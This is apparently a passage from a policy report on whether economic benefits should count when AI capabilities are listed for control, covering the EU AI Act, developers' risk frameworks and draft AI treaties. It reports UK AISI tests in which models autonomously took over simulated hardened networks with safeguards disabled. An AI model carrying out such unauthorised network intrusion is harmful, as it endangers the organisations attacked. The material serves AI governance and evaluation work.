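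The ruling brings economics into the assessment only indirectly. Whether inspectors catch misuse depends partly on how many of them a government can afford, and this affects how much harm will occur. Nothing in the ruling allows the value of the beef trade to count as evidence that hormones are safe. For risks to animals and plants, though, under the same agreement, governments must consider lost production and the cost of control when they assess the risk and choose a measure. A tribunal could hardly have read a strict separation into that text, so drafters who want one would have to write it into the treaty.

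Peel argues in *Risk Regulation Under the WTO SPS Agreement* that WTO disputes have increasingly relied on science because it looks neutral. As a result, questions about values are left to science, whose authority comes from appearing value-free. Many Europeans, for example, did not want hormones in their beef, whatever the risk, but their governments had to defend the ban as a health measure.

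## How AI laws, developers' thresholds and treaty proposals treat benefits

No treaty yet lists AI capabilities the way the Stockholm Convention lists chemicals. But the European Union has lists and thresholds for AI that its officials can change, some AI companies have adopted their own thresholds, and campaigners and researchers have drafted treaties. Most of these texts mention the benefits of AI, but few explain how to weigh them.

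### High-risk uses in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for uses of AI and for the models behind them. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Software that ranks job applicants is one example. Listing does not ban a use, but it requires the company that supplies the system to manage its risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible, among other duties.

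Changing most of the Act takes new legislation, but the Commission can add uses to Annex III on its own unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission has to review the list every year (European Commission, 2025).

Under Article 7, a use can be added only if it falls within one of the eight areas and poses a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. To assess that risk, the Commission must consider eleven factors, including how severe the harm could be, whether people can opt out and whether the outcome can be reversed. Another factor is the size and likelihood of the benefit to individuals, groups or society.

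Benefit is therefore part of the test for risk. A tutoring program that raises pupils' marks is harder to list than an equally dangerous one that does not, even though better marks do not make the program less likely to treat some pupils unfairly. The factor makes more sense for improvements in product safety, which it expressly includes, because a system that prevents accidents removes one harm while creating another. With other benefits, the Commission could conclude that a risk is too low to list when it means that the risk is worth taking, which REACH's risk committee may not do.

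Article 7 does not mention the supplier's compliance costs. It counts the benefit of using the system, even though a listed system can stay on the market and keep providing that benefit. If the tutoring program is worth €10 million a year to its users and the new duties cost its maker €200,000, listing it would probably cost only the €200,000. The €10 million matters only if the duties would drive the program off the market.

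The Commission applies the same factors when it removes a use from the list, so benefits can also support removal. But the use must no longer pose a significant risk, and removing it must not lower the overall level of protection.

### General-purpose models and market reach

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", who must test them for dangerous weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

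A model can enter this category in two ways under the European Commission's *Article 51*. It can have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The panel's role is a little like that of a treaty's review committee.

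Annex XIII gives the criteria for designation. Several concern capability, and according to European Commission guidance on AI agents, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. This is probably the closest that EU law comes to listing a capability. Other criteria concern reach, including the number of individual users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

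Recital 111, in the explanatory preamble to the EU's AI Act, allows systemic risk to arise from a model's market reach as well as from high capabilities. If two models have the same capabilities, but 12,000 European companies have access to one and 300 have access to the other, the first is more likely to be designated as posing systemic risk, because a flaw in it could cause harm in 12,000 companies at once.

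Commercial success therefore tends to count in favour of control under Annex XIII, whereas benefit counts against it under Article 7. The provisions do not strictly contradict each other, because reach measures exposure and a popular model may do little good. But Article 7 itself also treats wide use as a reason to list a system, so if a tutoring program helps many pupils, the number of users counts towards listing it and the benefit to them counts against. Production volume is ambiguous in the same way for chemicals.

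The two provisions also cover different things. Annex III covers particular uses, so officials can at least try to estimate the benefits of each. A general-purpose model may have thousands of uses, many of them unknown to its developer, and nobody could add up their benefits with much confidence. Counting users is easier, but no one can tell from the count whether the model helps or harms them.

Competition also affects the definition. Recital 111 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model could therefore stop meeting the definition, without becoming any safer, because rivals have released better ones. The presumption based on training compute would still apply, although a developer can argue that its model is an exception.

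The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the Commission must adjust the 10²⁵ threshold when technology makes this necessary. The Commission could lower the threshold because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, or raise it because cheaper and faster chips let more companies exceed it with models that are no longer exceptional.

### The amendments of July 2026

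The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text of 27 July shows no change to Article 51. The recital on the Commission's new delegated powers in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not mention the list of high-risk uses. The amendments gave economic concerns more weight elsewhere in the Act.

The clearest example is the timetable. The start date for the duties on high-risk uses in Annex III moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in certain regulated products, such as safety components, apply from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the original date risked a large rise in compliance costs. Nobody had to argue that the listed uses were safe or beneficial. Delay had a similar effect on the listing of American species.

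The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, one of the grounds for classifying AI in a product as high-risk. Its recitals exclude functions that serve only convenience, efficiency or better performance. This saves some companies money, but the stated reason is that such functions do not protect anyone's safety.

A new prohibition covers AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The recitals state that developers may still build systems able to generate and manipulate images. A supplier breaks the rule by marketing a system that is intended to produce the banned material, or one that lacks adequate safeguards and foreseeably and repeatedly produces it. The recitals exclude from the prohibition medical simulations and consensual clothing try-on apps that meet certain conditions, and testers may check whether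 a system complies.

These exclusions protect useful applications without a separate calculation of their value. They work because legislators could describe the harmful output fairly precisely. That would be harder for autonomous network intrusion, where an attacker and a company testing its own defences may want the model to perform the same steps.

### Developers' thresholds

Several AI companies have, in effect, set up their own two-stage procedures. They test new models for dangerous capabilities, and they have published rules on what they will do if a model reaches a threshold.

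Under the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff first report on whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level in a field such as cybersecurity, then report separately on whether the safeguards are good enough. An internal safety group reviews both reports and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision. Roughly, a model is at the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The definition does not depend on the model's revenue or its usefulness to network defenders.

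OpenAI placed its model GPT-6 Astra at the Critical cyber level on 1 September 2026. Two days later it began to release the model with its dangerous cyber functions restricted, and customers could use it for other work. A listed chemical can likewise remain in use under exemptions.

Commercial considerations could still have affected this decision in ways outsiders cannot see. OpenAI ran the procedure, designed the safeguards and stood to earn the revenue. The gap of only two days also suggests that it had settled the terms of release before announcing the finding. But a company that wanted to hide a problem would have been unlikely to put its flagship model at its highest risk level. The finding may even have had some commercial value, if customers took it as proof of Astra's capabilities.

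The 2025 framework lets a competitor's release affect the second stage. If another developer releases a model with a High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

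In February 2026, Anthropic gave competition a larger role in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, a pause depends partly on whether Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors. A pause of a few months may let competitors overtake a company with a short lead, but not one with a long lead.

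There is a reasonable safety argument for this condition, since a pause by Anthropic might protect nobody if a less careful developer would soon release an equally dangerous model. But every company in a close race can reason the same way, and then none will pause, even if all would prefer to. The velorine workshops faced a similar problem with switching to detergent.

Under these two companies' written policies, competition affects how they respond to a dangerous capability, but not whether they find that a model has it. This resembles a listing procedure that considers cost only after the hazard assessment. The main difference is that a company can rewrite its own rules, as Anthropic did, whereas a government usually needs other governments to agree before a treaty can change.

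### Three treaty proposals

Most proposals for an AI treaty would regulate models by the amount of computation used to train them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of such proposals, explains that computation is a useful first filter because more of it tends to produce more capable models, and that it is relatively easy to monitor because a few companies dominate the chip supply.

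A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model, in FLOP, is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table compares how the AI Act and some of the proposals would treat this model.

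| Text | Relevant threshold | Effect on the hypothetical model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | No presumption of systemic risk |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ FLOP | Below the threshold for regulation |
| Trager and others | 10²⁴ FLOP | Regulated |
| Bilge | 10²³ FLOP | Allowed only in a joint international laboratory |
| 2023 compute cap | 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the treaty's agency authorises it |

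One system could therefore ban a model that another system leaves free of special duties. The texts also count operations somewhat differently, so the same number may not represent training runs of exactly the same size.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring regulation above 10²¹. Governments would review the upper threshold at least once a year, and a future international agency would be responsible for adjusting both. Miotti expects the thresholds to fall over time as algorithms improve, whereas the EU's could also rise.

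The agency could lift Miotti's ban if it obtained compelling evidence that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. Safety is the only ground given for lifting the ban. The preamble acknowledges that advanced AI could benefit humanity, and one article contains a promise to share the benefits of safe AI around the world, but neither provides a way for benefits to affect a threshold.

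The second proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. It appears on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Governments would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, while smaller runs would need no approval. MIRI describes its numbers as best guesses.

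The draft gives several bodies the power to revise its rules:

- The Conference of the Parties, where every member state has one vote, adopts and revises annexes on the recommendation of a 15-member Executive Council.
- The head of the secretariat proposes changes to technical definitions and thresholds, and the council approves or rejects them.
- If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the secretariat can change certain limits immediately. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.
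- An amendment to the main text needs the acceptance of every member state. If the council recommends it, the amendment passes unless a member rejects it within ninety days.

The main text sets the training thresholds, but the secretariat and the council can change them without the full membership. If the council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, it votes. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could settle the matter if only ten members attended and all voted. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have guaranteed seats but no veto. Chrysotile could not have stayed off a list for twenty years under these rules, but it is doubtful whether the major AI powers would agree to them.

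MIRI's draft covers urgency more fully than economic value. It has no equivalent of the Stockholm Convention's Annex F, and it neither requires nor forbids the council to consider jobs, medical benefits or alternatives when changing a threshold. A government could vote against a lower limit to protect its own AI industry without having to give a reason.

MIRI's draft treaty allows for benefits mainly through exceptions. The council can vote by a two-thirds majority to authorise activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, in forms that the head of the secretariat considers safe. The formal test is safety, but MIRI presumably chose medicine and transport as examples because they are useful. The draft does not require an applicant to show that the work is essential or that a smaller model could not do it, which makes it looser in this respect than the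 Montreal Protocol's test for exemptions.

The absence of a socioeconomic stage follows fairly naturally from MIRI's fear of superintelligence, which it defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Few benefits would be worth that. But the thresholds would also cover models that cannot do this, because the drafters do not know at what point further progress would become fatal. Some of those models would be safe and valuable. The next section discusses whether and how a treaty should count that value.

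Scholefield and her co-authors propose a less restrictive arrangement, the conditional AI safety treaty. Developers could exceed a compute threshold under rigorous oversight, including audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were "unacceptable". They name no economic ground for imposing or lifting a pause in their summary of the treaty, and say its structure can adapt to new research.

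The word "unacceptable" could still allow the network to consider economic value. REACH uses the word alongside an express duty to consider socioeconomic impact, and the US Supreme Court interpreted the word "appropriate" to include cost. If the network is supposed to judge only danger, the treaty would need to state that explicitly.

The review also excludes economic harms from AI's effects on the labour market and global inequality, because the proposals it covers do not deal with them directly. These proposals mostly treat AI as a threat to safety and security, and contain little about whether it makes people richer or poorer.

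### What would count as evidence of a dangerous capability

All of these procedures need tests, and the tests are still poor. Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change a model's score. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has said evaluations cannot yet certify that a system is safe.

The review cites Luca Righetti, who argues that poor results are easier to interpret than good ones. A model that cannot answer questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that answers them well may still be unable to guide a beginner through the laboratory work. Righetti suggests designing tests that would persuade policymakers to act, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts with access to the model do better than those without it.

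Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil would make developers prove safety with positive evidence. This burden of proof has economic consequences even if the treaty contains no economic provisions. Customers must wait for a useful model while its developer gathers the evidence, whereas the model would stay available during that time if regulators had to prove danger. A small company that cannot afford the tests may give up.

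### The remits of the scientific panels

A treaty would also need someone to assess the evidence. Two international bodies already do related work, but neither has the job of recommending controls.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325 in August 2025. Its forty members serve in a personal capacity and assess research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Under the resolution, the panel's annual summary report should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe both a dangerous capability and its benefits but should not tell governments to restrict the capability. The panel's remit also excludes military AI, which could complicate its assessment of capabilities such as network intrusion that armies and companies both want.

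The International AI Safety Report has a narrower scope, covering what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers and governments might manage them. It acknowledges that AI has benefits but does not set out to assess them, and it makes no policy recommendations. The report grew out of the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The January 2025 edition had contributions from 33 countries.

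Either body could supply evidence for a hazard assessment. But unlike the Stockholm review committee, both survey a whole field instead of judging one nominated item, and no treaty obliges governments to respond to their findings.

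## Whether economic value should count when an AI capability is listed

A treaty that asked a review committee to recommend capability listings would have to settle whether the committee, or the governments it advises, may consider what a capability is worth. The laws and treaties on chemicals, drugs and species suggest four designs:

- Hazard-only: economic value never counts, as under the Delaney Clause.
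- Two-stage: experts assess the hazard first, and value counts only in the choice of controls and exemptions, as under the amended Toxic Substances Control Act.
- Balancing: a single decision weighs hazard against value, as in a REACH restriction.
- Free refusal: the criteria ignore value, but a state may refuse a listing on any ground, as under the Rotterdam Convention.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) addresses a closely related question about AI, but it was written for companies and national regulators. Any lesson for an AI treaty from this paper or from the record on chemicals is therefore an inference.

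### Evidence from the UK's intrusion tests

Suppose a government nominates autonomous network intrusion. The proposed entry covers any model that can take control of a well-secured network without human help or a weakness planted by testers. Criminals could use such a model to steal data, and a company could use it to find weaknesses in its own network before criminals do. The model would take much the same steps in both cases.

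The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models for this ability on The Last Ones, a simulated company network described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, so this result would not satisfy the proposed entry.

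AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, which has encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated protection on its machines and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

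A committee would have some reasons to hesitate. Zero Energy had no security staff, cloud services or real users. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems they were supposed to break into first, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

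The configuration error is the most serious of these doubts because it concerns what the models can do. The safeguards matter because they affect who can use those capabilities. Suppose the committee accepts the evidence and finds that both Astra models meet the entry.

### The same finding under each design

In this example, listing a capability bans the release and use of any model that has it, unless an exemption applies. The figures are invented and serve only to compare the designs.

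Models with the capability are worth €100 billion a year in ordinary uses such as writing and programming, and another €12 billion to network defenders. Unrestricted release causes €150 billion of damage a year if attackers can use the models against real networks, and none if defences hold. Governments could instead restrict access, giving the public a version that refuses intrusion work and only vetted defenders the full one. This would keep €95 billion of the ordinary value and €9 billion of the defensive value, and would reduce any damage to a tenth.

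| Policy | Value kept | Damage if attackers succeed | Net value at a 50% chance of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted release | €112bn | €150bn | €37bn |
| Restricted access | €104bn | €15bn | €96.5bn |
| Ban | €0 | €0 | €0 |

The four designs would probably treat the finding as follows:

| Design | What goes on the list | When | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-only | The capability, covering every model that has it | At the first COP after the finding | None |
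| Two-stage | The same | After a further evaluation of perhaps six months | Vetted defenders, safety testers, public versions that refuse intrusion work |
| Balancing | Nothing, or only release to unvetted users | Once the committee has estimated both harm and value | Built into the entry |
| Free refusal | The capability, or nothing | When the last objecting state gives way | Whatever the objectors obtain in return, if the treaty allows exemptions |

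The hazard-only design gives the worst result on these figures. It loses €100 billion worth of writing and programming because the same models can break into networks, and it also takes those models away from defenders.

The result under balancing depends on which policies the committee compares. If it considers only a ban and unrestricted release, it will leave the capability off the list, because unrestricted release has an expected net value of €37 billion and a ban has none. A ban is better than unrestricted release only when the chance of damage exceeds about 75 per cent (112 ÷ 150). This comparison omits restricted access, which is better than unrestricted release once that chance exceeds about 6 per cent, because it gives up €8 billion of value to avoid €135 billion of possible damage. The American judges who struck down the asbestos ban in 1991 complained about a similar omission.

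Under free refusal, the government of a country where the main developers are based could block the listing without mentioning the €112 billion. If the treaty required consensus, the capability might stay off the list for as long as chrysotile has.

### Benefits in the criteria

The committee in this example applies an existing entry, and Koessler and her co-authors think benefits should be considered earlier, when the entry is written. They distinguish a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, which describes what a model must be able to do before extra safety measures apply. They recommend setting the risk threshold first and deriving the capability threshold from it. Decisions would then rest mainly on the capability threshold, because estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable.

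For intrusion, governments might first decide that AI must not add more than one percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack costing over €10 billion. Analysts would then trace how a model's abilities could lead to such an attack, and look for the level of ability at which the added chance exceeds that limit. The entry would describe that level.

Safety guidance in other industries often tells regulators to disregard benefits once a risk is unacceptably high. Koessler and colleagues read this as a rule for applying a threshold, and argue that whoever sets the threshold should always count the benefits. If a treaty followed their view, negotiators would weigh the value of AI once, when they write the criteria, and the committee would then apply the criteria without reopening the question. The first stage of listing could therefore ignore value and still use criteria that reflect it.

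This makes the criteria hard to write. Maritime regulators looked at aviation to work out how much benefit should outweigh the risk of one death, and they measured that benefit by company revenue. The paper objects to copying this method because revenue may not capture many of AI's benefits to society, such as fundamental scientific advances. Revenue can also overstate the benefit. When a company buys a cyber tool to match a rival's spending, the developer's revenue rises whether or not anyone becomes safer.

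Koessler and her co-authors do not insist on a strict separation either. They accept that a company might leave a capability threshold where it is, despite a high risk estimate, because the capability is very beneficial. That flexibility is sensible while the estimates are poor. In a treaty, though, it would let governments raise a threshold just after a valuable model had crossed it. Koessler and her co-authors themselves argue for fixing thresholds in advance, partly because companies tend to rationalise risks afterwards.

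The UK government has not yet faced this choice. In late November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement on AI, which he wants to pursue through Britain's G20 presidency. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* lists four guardrails, including that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and that AI is "built for science and medicine" and kept away from bad actors. As reported, neither aim takes priority, so a committee applying the guardrails to network intrusion would have to make the trade-off itself.

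### Reasons to keep value out of the first stage

Assessors who know how much money is at stake may demand more proof. In the example, an assessor who weighs the consequences of error would want to be 75 per cent sure that attackers can cause the damage if a finding is expected to bring a ban, but only 6 per cent sure if it is expected to bring restricted access. The Zero Energy results are the same in both cases. A fixed test, such as solving a hardened network in at least half of ten runs, would stop the expected control from changing the finding.

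Developers could still try to influence the test. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that one set of its tests limits each task to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, and that this limit understates what models can do. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated networks. A developer that wanted to stay off the list could give good technical reasons for the lower limit. A rule against considering economic value cannot prevent this, but independent testers could publish the limit they used and rerun the test with a higher one.

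An estimate of benefits is much harder to rerun. AISI mentions that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models, but it gives no figure. The companies that sell the models hold most of the data on how customers use them, and they gain if the benefits look large. This is a good reason to keep such claims out of the hazard finding, but a weaker reason to ignore them altogether, since a committee could commission its own trial. It might give the model to some security teams and not to others, then count the serious flaws each group found and fixed.

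A different argument is that some harms are so severe that no benefit could compensate for them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They propose limits on training and research until AI can advance without such risks. They concede that the agreement would mean forgoing beneficial capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they judge the alternative worse.

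That judgement is itself a comparison of costs and risks, which the drafters make once for everyone. If their 10 per cent is roughly right, officials who weighed economic value honestly in each case would reach the same conclusion. Excluding value then mainly protects against officials who weigh it dishonestly, or who play down a small probability of extinction because so much money is at stake. The second danger is real because nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk against experience.

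But the argument does not carry over easily to network intrusion. A wave of attacks could be terrible and still leave people able to recover and change the rules. Some regulators already treat larger disasters more strictly while still considering cost in some cases. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch nuclear guideline that tolerates an accident killing ten people at a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000, but one killing a hundred people at only 1 in 10 million. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In many industries, operators must reduce a risk between two such limits until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit.

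A treaty could borrow this arrangement by allowing no exemptions for capabilities that threaten irreversible catastrophe, and time-limited exemptions for capabilities like intrusion. Governments would then disagree about which group a capability belongs to, much as they might over the Stockholm Convention's annexes, and developers would have an incentive to argue for the group that allows exemptions.

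### Reasons to let value in

A general-purpose model has some capacity for many kinds of harm. An entry for models that "could assist a cyberattack" would cover almost any system that can write code or a convincing email. If listing decisions ignored economic value, the list might cover most of the industry.

Koessler and her co-authors discuss a related objection, that AI resembles electricity and its developers can't foresee or be responsible for everything people do with it. They call the concern valid, but reply that regulators can specify which effects count. They think the case for risk thresholds is strongest where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no downstream company could be held accountable.

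The intrusion entry shows that narrow wording can work, because it separates the two Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol, but it may not do so for long. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*, AISI says that comparable abilities may appear in 2027 in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If most new models eventually met the entry's criteria, governments bound by a hazard-only treaty would have to ban them all or rewrite the entry to let the useful ones through. They would probably rewrite it, and so would count economic value under a treaty that claims to consider only hazard.

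This is a strong objection to the hazard-only design. It is weaker against a two-stage procedure, which can list a common capability and exempt its ordinary uses. The drawback is a long list of exemptions, as the Stockholm parties found with chlorpyrifos, and a small developer may struggle to show that it qualifies for one.

Another argument for considering value early is that listing alone affects markets. Customers might cancel contracts and investors might sell their shares on the day of a hazard finding, months before any government considers an exemption. This is an inference for AI capabilities, and the nearest parallel is the unproven claim that a Rotterdam listing shuts farmers out of certified markets.

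Even if the effect is large, some of it is desirable. A hospital that stops using a model because of an accurate finding has learned something it needed to know. Defenders also need such findings. After the Zero Energy results, Haigh advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days. A committee that withheld those results to protect a developer's share price would have delayed that advice.

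Some market losses would come only from confusion. A firm that uses a listed model for bookkeeping may not know whether it will have to switch. Governments could reduce this confusion by agreeing on standard exemptions when they write the criteria, so that the firm could see on the day of the finding that it can keep using the model.

### What counts as an alternative

Velorine's users could use detergent as an alternative. For a model that can break into networks, "alternative" might mean at least four things, and only two of them would replace the model.

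The closest equivalent to detergent is a narrower model, which a developer might train to find flaws in program code but not to move through a network. Defenders would lose something, because they often show that a flaw matters by breaking in. It is also unclear how cleanly the abilities separate. Help Net Security reports that the Astra models drew on protocol analysis, operating-system internals and cryptography, formed hypotheses, and built their own tools. Much of that is ordinary technical research, and a model that could not do it would probably also be worse at programming.

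Restricting access to a model reduces the number of people who can use its dangerous functions but leaves the model in place. According to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, OpenAI told The Guardian that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has tighter limits and that access to its cyber functions requires separate verification. Safeguards, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, also leave the capability in place. Both measures resemble the sealed machines that reduced workers' exposure to velorine. A treaty should treat them as controls, because a company that restricts access to a dangerous model has not shown that society could manage without it.

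If restricted access counted as an alternative, a developer could satisfy a Montreal-style test just by vetting its customers, and would have no duty to look for a safer kind of model. But a committee that counted only substitutes might overlook the measure that gives the best result in the example.

Defenders can also use other methods, including human testers and better basic security. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports an NCSC finding that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began through flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or remote services. Organisations already know how to reduce all four risks. Haigh said the necessary tools and standards exist and only the urgency is new.

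These methods might be good enough if a treaty kept intrusion models away from criminals, since a yearly inspection by human experts might then protect most companies. But if criminals could use such models to run an attack for a few hundred dollars, a yearly inspection would be a poor substitute for testing the network every night. The case for a defenders' exemption therefore becomes stronger as the treaty becomes less effective. This argument doesn't apply to pesticides such as chlorpyrifos, because farmers don't need them to protect themselves from other people's use of them.

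If open-weight models do catch up in 2027, a ban without a defenders' exemption would mainly take the capability away from people who obey the ban. An exemption could still require applicants to show that human testing or a narrower model would not meet their needs. It could also expire after a year, since one of those alternatives may be adequate by then.

### Hazard and use in a model with many capabilities

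In one respect, testers can separate hazard from use more easily for AI than for chemicals. AISI gave the models an objective, switched off their safeguards and counted how often they succeeded. It didn't need to know who would use the models or what for. To assess risk, a committee would also have to ask whether a real attacker could get past the safeguards, find a way into a network and avoid its security team. Mathur quotes AISI describing these as important barriers between a controlled test and effective use.

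The measured hazard still depends on how testers run the model. A chemical's half-life in water also varies with conditions, but chemists know most of those conditions. A model may do better with a larger budget, different supporting software or a person steering it. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. A model's failure in a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. The committee could record a success as a finding and a failure as "not shown under these conditions", so that nobody mistakes the failure for proof that the model is safe.

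Deciding which object has the hazard is harder. The entry names a capability, but the ban applies to models, and one model may have dozens of capabilities. Suppose a company sells a public version that refuses intrusion work and a full version for vetted defenders, both running on the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Exempting the public version makes sense for ordinary customers, who get a different product from the defenders, but a thief who copied the weights would have the same model whichever version they came from. The exemption could therefore permit public use while requiring the developer to guard both versions as if they were unrestricted. This would raise costs for the bookkeeping firm's supplier even though bookkeeping is harmless.

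Assessing risk instead of hazard would again require considering how a capability is used, and would also require choosing a baseline for comparison. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks between September 2025 and August 2026. It gave support in 337 cases, of which 80 were nationally significant. A risk assessment of the Astra models would have to estimate how many more such attacks they would cause. Koessler and colleagues favour measuring this added risk, but note that it is unclear whether the baseline should include the AI systems that competitors already offer or are expected to release.

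If economic value counts when a capability is listed, every developer can say that its own model adds little risk. Five companies might release equally dangerous models, each arguing correctly that attackers could use one of the other four. According to the paper, such reasoning could lead all of them to behave recklessly. Listing the capability avoids this, because the committee would consider the effect of such models being generally available rather than the effect of adding one more. That is a good reason for a treaty to start from capabilities, even if governments later consider risk and value when they grant exemptions to particular products.

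### Whether sequential stages are too slow

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on substantially exceeded that trend. Progress in 2026 was faster than the institute forecast, even though the institute kept raising its forecasts, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

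Chlorpyrifos took about 40 months to get from screening to listing. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task AI can complete would grow more than 300-fold in that time. AISI does not present its trend as a prediction, and so long an extrapolation is almost certainly wrong in detail, but it shows how far AI capabilities could outpace the listing process. The socioeconomic evaluation took only about 11 of the 40 months, and without it the growth would still be about 70-fold. Most of the delay came from the scientific stage and the wait for the COP, so listing would still be too slow if the two stages were merged or the economics dropped.

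A faster committee would also need tests that stay useful. A model solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used that test. Models can also improve without a new release. After its April report, AISI received a later version of Claude Mythos Preview, which solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and completed a second network that the earlier version had failed to complete. An entry that named particular models would therefore go out of date within weeks, while one that described a test result would cover new versions automatically.

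Governments would still have to revise the entry. Scholefield and colleagues note that Heim and Koessler want thresholds for training computation reviewed as often as every couple of months. A technical committee could probably review an intrusion test every few months. A full COP could hardly meet that often, so it would have to delegate the revisions and keep the power to overturn them.

The two-stage procedure could also let a hazard finding trigger provisional restrictions at once, with the economic evaluation following while they were in force. This would reverse the usual order. The 1961 drug convention already allows provisional control. In the invented example, six months of restricted access would cost about €4 billion in lost value, and a ban of the same length would cost €56 billion. The provisional measure should therefore be restricted access unless the possible harm is irreversible.

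Provisional measures need a rule for what happens if the evaluation is late. If the measures lapse automatically, a developer that holds the economic data can end them by supplying it slowly. If they continue, governments that dislike the technology have no reason to finish the evaluation. Continuing is the safer default when costs are as unequal as in the example, but affected companies should be able to demand a decision by a fixed date.

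Even an immediate restriction may come too late if testing starts after release. OpenAI released the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before AISI published its results. A developer can withdraw or restrict a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. For open-weight models, the hazard assessment would have to finish before release.
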